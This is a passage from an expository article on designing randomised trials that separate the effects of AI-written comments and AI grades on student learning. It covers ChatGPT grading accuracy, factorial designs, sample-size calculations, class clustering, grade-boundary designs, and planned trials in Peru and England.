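Separately, both models graded all 417 scripts from the two courses five times each. No student saw these grades. The researchers told the models to be as strict as Oxford University, but on average ChatGPT 3.5 graded 1.3 standard deviations above the human marker and ChatGPT 4 graded 0.9 above. But both models graded the research proposals more than two standard deviations below the human marker, apparently because they marked them as if they were finished essays.

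The models also ranked the students differently from the human marker, with correlations of only 0.30 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.45 for ChatGPT 4. The average script moved 28 percentile places under ChatGPT 3.5 and 25 under ChatGPT 4. Shuffling the scripts at random would move them about 33 places, so neither ranking was much better than random. The paper reports these shifts as statistically significant, but it counts a shift in either direction as positive, so a second human marker would also have differed significantly from the first. The study had no second marker to show how much of the disagreement was normal.

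Repeated grades for the same script had an average standard deviation of 7.6 points for ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.4 for ChatGPT 4. The newer models in the Cambridge study of degree essays graded much more consistently.

These grades also make the trial of the comments harder to interpret. A second-year student with a promising proposal could get a good grade from the human marker alongside comments from a model that would have graded it far lower. The trial tested AI comments paired with a human grade, which is a sensible arrangement for a university, but an AI grader normally returns its own grade with its comments.

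### Grade shown or hidden, comments or none

To measure the separate effects of an AI grader's comments and its grade, researchers need to vary both in the same trial, which is called a factorial design. The AI grades and comments on every student's work, and the researchers then randomly assign each student to see the grade, the comments, both or neither.

| | Grade hidden | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|
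| No comments | **N**: a reminder of the rubric and time to rework the piece | **G**: the grade and the same time |
| AI comments | **C**: the comments and the same time | **B**: both, and the same time |

When the software grades and comments on every student's work, the trial varies only what each student sees. The comments must not reveal the grade, so they can't include remarks such as "you lost two marks for this". Researchers can prevent such remarks by requesting the comments first and the grade separately afterwards. Once the final test is over, students can see whatever was hidden from them.

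If each letter stands for the average score of that group on a later test, the results are:

effect of comments without a grade = C − N

effect of comments with a grade = B − G

main effect of comments = the average of these two

interaction = (B − G) − (C − N)

Grader A's comments add 63 − 60 = 3 points without a grade and 62 − 61 = 1 point with one. The main effect is 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The interaction is −2 points, or −0.2 standard deviations, because the grade reduces the benefit of the comments. Grader B's comments have no effect with or without a grade, so the interaction is zero.

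Two studies cover parts of this trial. In Madrid, Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias compared comments with and without a grade, though teachers wrote the comments. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Generated Feedback on Math Quiz Scores* compares marks with and without AI comments. Over 14 weeks, 170 pupils at a private school in the Philippines took maths quizzes, and those who scored below 80% retook a similar quiz after feedback. Pupils who got explanations, hints and encouragement from ChatGPT-3.5 as well as their marks gained more than those who saw only which answers were right (*d* = 0.40). Both groups knew which answers were wrong, so the trial can't show what the comments would have done without the marks. The two studies' results also can't simply be combined, because the students, subjects and comments all differed.

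Lipnevich and Smith, and later Koenka, did randomise all four combinations, but before language models could write comments.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help in maths practice alongside a mastery rule that aimed for three correct answers in a row. The rule alone did not improve results on a delayed test. The most encouraging results came when the AI help was built into the mastery routine, though those gains were only marginally significant.

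### How many students the trial would need

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, at the 5% significance level. For a comparison of two groups of individually randomised students, the number needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 students in each group, or 784 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

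The factorial trial can measure the main effect of comments with the same 784 students, 196 in each of the four groups, because half of them get comments and half don't. It can also measure the main effect of the grade without more students.

Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many students. The main effect is the average of two differences, and averaging cancels some of the chance variation. The interaction is one difference minus the other, so its standard error is twice as large in the same sample, and standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size.

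| Question, for an effect of 0.2 | Students in each of the four groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do comments help on average? | 196 | 784 |
| Do comments help students who see no grade? | 392 | 1,568 |
| Does the grade change how much comments help? | 784 | 3,136 |

An interaction of 0.2 is substantial, since it means Grader A's grade removes two-thirds of the benefit of its comments. The trial would still need 3,136 students to detect this reliably. With 784 students, it would fail to detect the interaction about 70% of the time.

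A good test before the trial reduces the number of students needed, because it accounts for differences between students that have nothing to do with the feedback. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the trial needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many students, or about 1,600 for the interaction. That is still nearly 15 times as many as took part at Royal Holloway.

### Randomising whole classes

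Schools often prefer to give a whole class the same feedback, partly because students compare notes. But students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so 30 classmates give less information than 30 unrelated students. The number of students must go up by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the class size and *ρ* (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 30 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The main effect of comments then needs about 3,060 students in 102 classes, and the interaction about 12,230 students in 408 classes.

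Even a large trial of whole classes can give an imprecise estimate. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit of 0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59, on exams that students typically took on paper under supervision. The interval is wide even though the researchers compared each class's results with its past ones, which normally reduces noise. Instructors designed their own AI tools, so the trial also doesn't isolate the effect of comments.

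The power calculation is also easy to get wrong. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) randomised 48 sections of first-year science courses at four universities to four kinds of feedback. Assuming 26 students per section, an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and an effect of 0.25, Ates gives an 82% chance of detecting a difference between conditions. That figure fits a comparison of 24 sections with 24, but each kind of feedback had only 12. Comparing two groups of 12 gives a chance of about 50%, unless the baseline scores explain a lot of the variation.

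Researchers could avoid part of the increase in sample size by deciding by class whether students see grades, and choosing at random within each class who gets comments. Each class then has its own comparison group, so a strong class or a good teacher raises both groups' results equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. Testing the interaction would take about the same 3,136 students as before, as long as the comments help about equally in every class. However, students may show one another their comments, which would make the effect look smaller.

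### What else the trial would need

Ates's trial also shows why the outcome measured and the time spent matter. The 1,176 students went through three rounds of drafting, feedback and revision. One group got comments from two classmates and another got comments from GPT-5. A third group assessed their own drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments, and a fourth combined self-assessment with comments from classmates and GPT-5. About two weeks after the final round, all the students wrote about a new topic under supervision, without AI or the internet. The table shows averages adjusted for the students' earlier results, with both outcomes on the same 4-to-16 scale.

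| Feedback | Gain from draft to revision | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-assessment, classmates, then GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who received GPT-5's comments improved their drafts more than students who received classmates' comments (*d* = 0.25), but they later scored slightly lower without help (*d* = −0.12, not statistically significant). If the trial had ended at the revision, its results would have favoured GPT-5.

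Students who assessed their own drafts first did better on both outcomes, but they also did more work, as Ates acknowledges. No group assessed its drafts without getting AI comments afterwards, so the trial can't show whether GPT-5 added anything to the self-assessment. In the factorial trial, the group that gets neither grade nor comments should have the rubric while it works and spend as long on its draft as the other groups.

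People who don't know what feedback each student saw should mark the later test. In the Michigan trial, the model behind the suggestions also scored the drafts. The official marks would not have been independent of the feedback either, because Lu and colleagues had the TAs grade each final draft with the same version of the tool, AI or non-AI, that they had used to comment on it. The markers should also be new to the work, unlike the instructors who scored the projects in Padua.

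The later test needs to be supervised and given after a delay. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly let some undergraduates use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Students with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves, but an immediate test would not have shown it.

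Students in the groups without comments can paste their work into a chatbot and get comments anyway. If 40% of them do, and those comments are as good as the grader's, a true effect of 0.20 would be measured as 0.12, and detecting it would take 2.8 times as many students. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds research in schools, tells bidders in *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026) to consider outside AI use as a confounder and to collect data on participants' earlier experience of AI. An anonymous survey can estimate outside use. Preventing it is harder, but a reader commenting on No More Marking's *How do you know your feedback is working?* describes a study of A-level answers in which students redrafted in supervised sessions without access to AI.

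The software should log which students opened the comments, how long they kept them open, and what they changed in their work. Reading times need some care, because a browser tab left open overnight can look like ten hours of reading. Ates capped the longest times for this reason. The main analysis should still include every student in the group to which they were randomised, and the logs can help explain a weak effect.

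Researchers should keep the name and version of the model, the dates, the settings, the full prompt and every comment. Researchers at Royal Holloway pasted scripts into a chat window, where a company can change the model between assignments. Ates fixed the settings and allowed one generation per draft, so nobody could pick the best of several comments. Saving the essays and comments would at least let later researchers check whether a newer model's comments are more accurate.

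All of this should be in a public plan before the trial starts. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, reviewed 75 studies of AI in education and could verify such a plan for only 14. Results were broadly positive in 9 of those 14 and in 49 of all 75, nearly the same share, which Deming takes as a sign that publication bias is not a serious problem. This is mildly reassuring, but 14 is a small number, and the 75 would not include a trial that registered a plan and never released its results.

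### What grade boundaries could reveal

A regression discontinuity design can provide some evidence on the effect of grades without a trial. At a British university, where a first starts at 70, an essay marked 70 gets a first and one marked 69 gets an upper second, though the two are about equally good. If students just above the line do better or worse on later unaided work than those just below it, the label is the likely cause.

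Comparing students just above and just below a grade boundary could show whether a better label encourages students or makes them stop trying. If only some students also got comments, researchers could check whether the jump at the boundary differed between the two groups, which would give a rough estimate of how grades and comments interact. If everyone gets comments, the design can't show what the comments do.

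Comparing essays just above and just below a grade boundary works only if nobody can choose which side an essay lands on, and human markers often can. Royal Holloway requires marks that end in 2, 5 or 8, so no essay gets 69 or 70, and a marker who hesitates between 68 and 72 is deciding whether to give a first. An AI grader has no personal tie to the student that might lead it to raise a mark, so its marks may suit this design better, provided they don't cluster at round numbers such as 70.

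The design also needs many students. If 1,000 students get marks with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, only about 50 would get 68 or 69, and about the same number would get 70 or 71. Comparing two groups of 50 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. The result applies only to students near the boundary, and the effect may be quite different for someone with a mark of 45.

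A cut-off is even more useful if it decides which comments a student gets. No More Marking, which runs national writing assessments in England, did this with Year 6 pupils, aged 10 and 11. After a first draft, the lowest-scoring third got questions on capital letters, the middle third got questions on run-on sentences and the top third got questions on vocabulary, and then the pupils redrafted. Pupils just either side of a cut-off wrote about equally well but practised different things, so comparing their redrafts would show which kind of feedback helped borderline pupils more. About 36,000 pupils took the first assessment, but only 3,851 redrafted, and few of those would be close to a cut-off. No More Marking says the project is not a randomised trial, and it has not announced a comparison at the cut-offs.

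### Trials planned or under way

The largest trials of AI comments are in Peru, where primary pupils do weekly sets of 30 maths exercises on a platform called Apprendemos. *The Effects of AI Feedback* (Aulagnon and colleagues, 2025) registers a one-week trial with 43,002 pupils in December 2025. Half see only whether each answer is right. The other half also get an AI-written hint after a first mistake, and an explanation with the correct answer after a second. These messages draw on the pupil's past responses as well as the current one, so they are personalised in the more demanding sense.

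Aulagnon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert vs. AI Feedback*, had registered a version for the week before with a third group, which gets explanations that experts wrote in advance for each wrong answer. Aulagnon and colleagues (2026) registered the three-group design again, under the same title, for June 2026 with 40,155 pupils. Comparing the AI feedback with the experts' explanations would show whether it matters that an AI wrote the feedback for the individual pupil. None of the three entries gives results.

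If all 43,002 pupils took part, the two-group trial could detect an effect as small as 0.03. Fewer will, because the sample includes anyone who had logged in at least once in the previous year. The test is the last five exercises of the same set, so it measures learning over minutes. Pupils who tire of reading explanations might stop before they reach it, which would make the groups less comparable. Every pupil sees right-or-wrong marks throughout, so these trials, like the one in the Philippines, compare marks plus comments with marks alone.

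In England, EEF's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI* announced up to £2.5 million for studies of how these tools affect learning, with the first findings expected in 2027. On 27 November 2026, EEF invited schools to join three randomised trials, planned for spring and summer 2027.

| Who runs the trial | Pupils | What it compares | Test | Schools sought |
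|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian, a research company | Year 9 (ages 13–14), maths | Homework with Google Gemini's Guided Learning mode, or with the usual support | In class, after six weeks | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 (ages 14–15), science | Revision with a guided chatbot, a standard chatbot or no AI | Unaided, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9, biology | Learning with and without AI tools | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

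All three use later tests, which most trials of AI feedback have lacked, but none is a trial of AI comments on marked work. Bidders could study feedback, but the EEF asked them to test general tools such as ChatGPT and to avoid products made for education, which rules out most AI graders.

An AI grader is more likely to get a trial through the EdTech Testbed, which EEF and the Department for Education launched in May 2026. Its first stage is up to 100 rapid evaluations of products in schools and colleges, including some that use generative AI. Randomised trials will follow. A marking tool that reached those trials would already produce a grade and comments for every pupil, so hiding the grade from half of them would add little to the cost.
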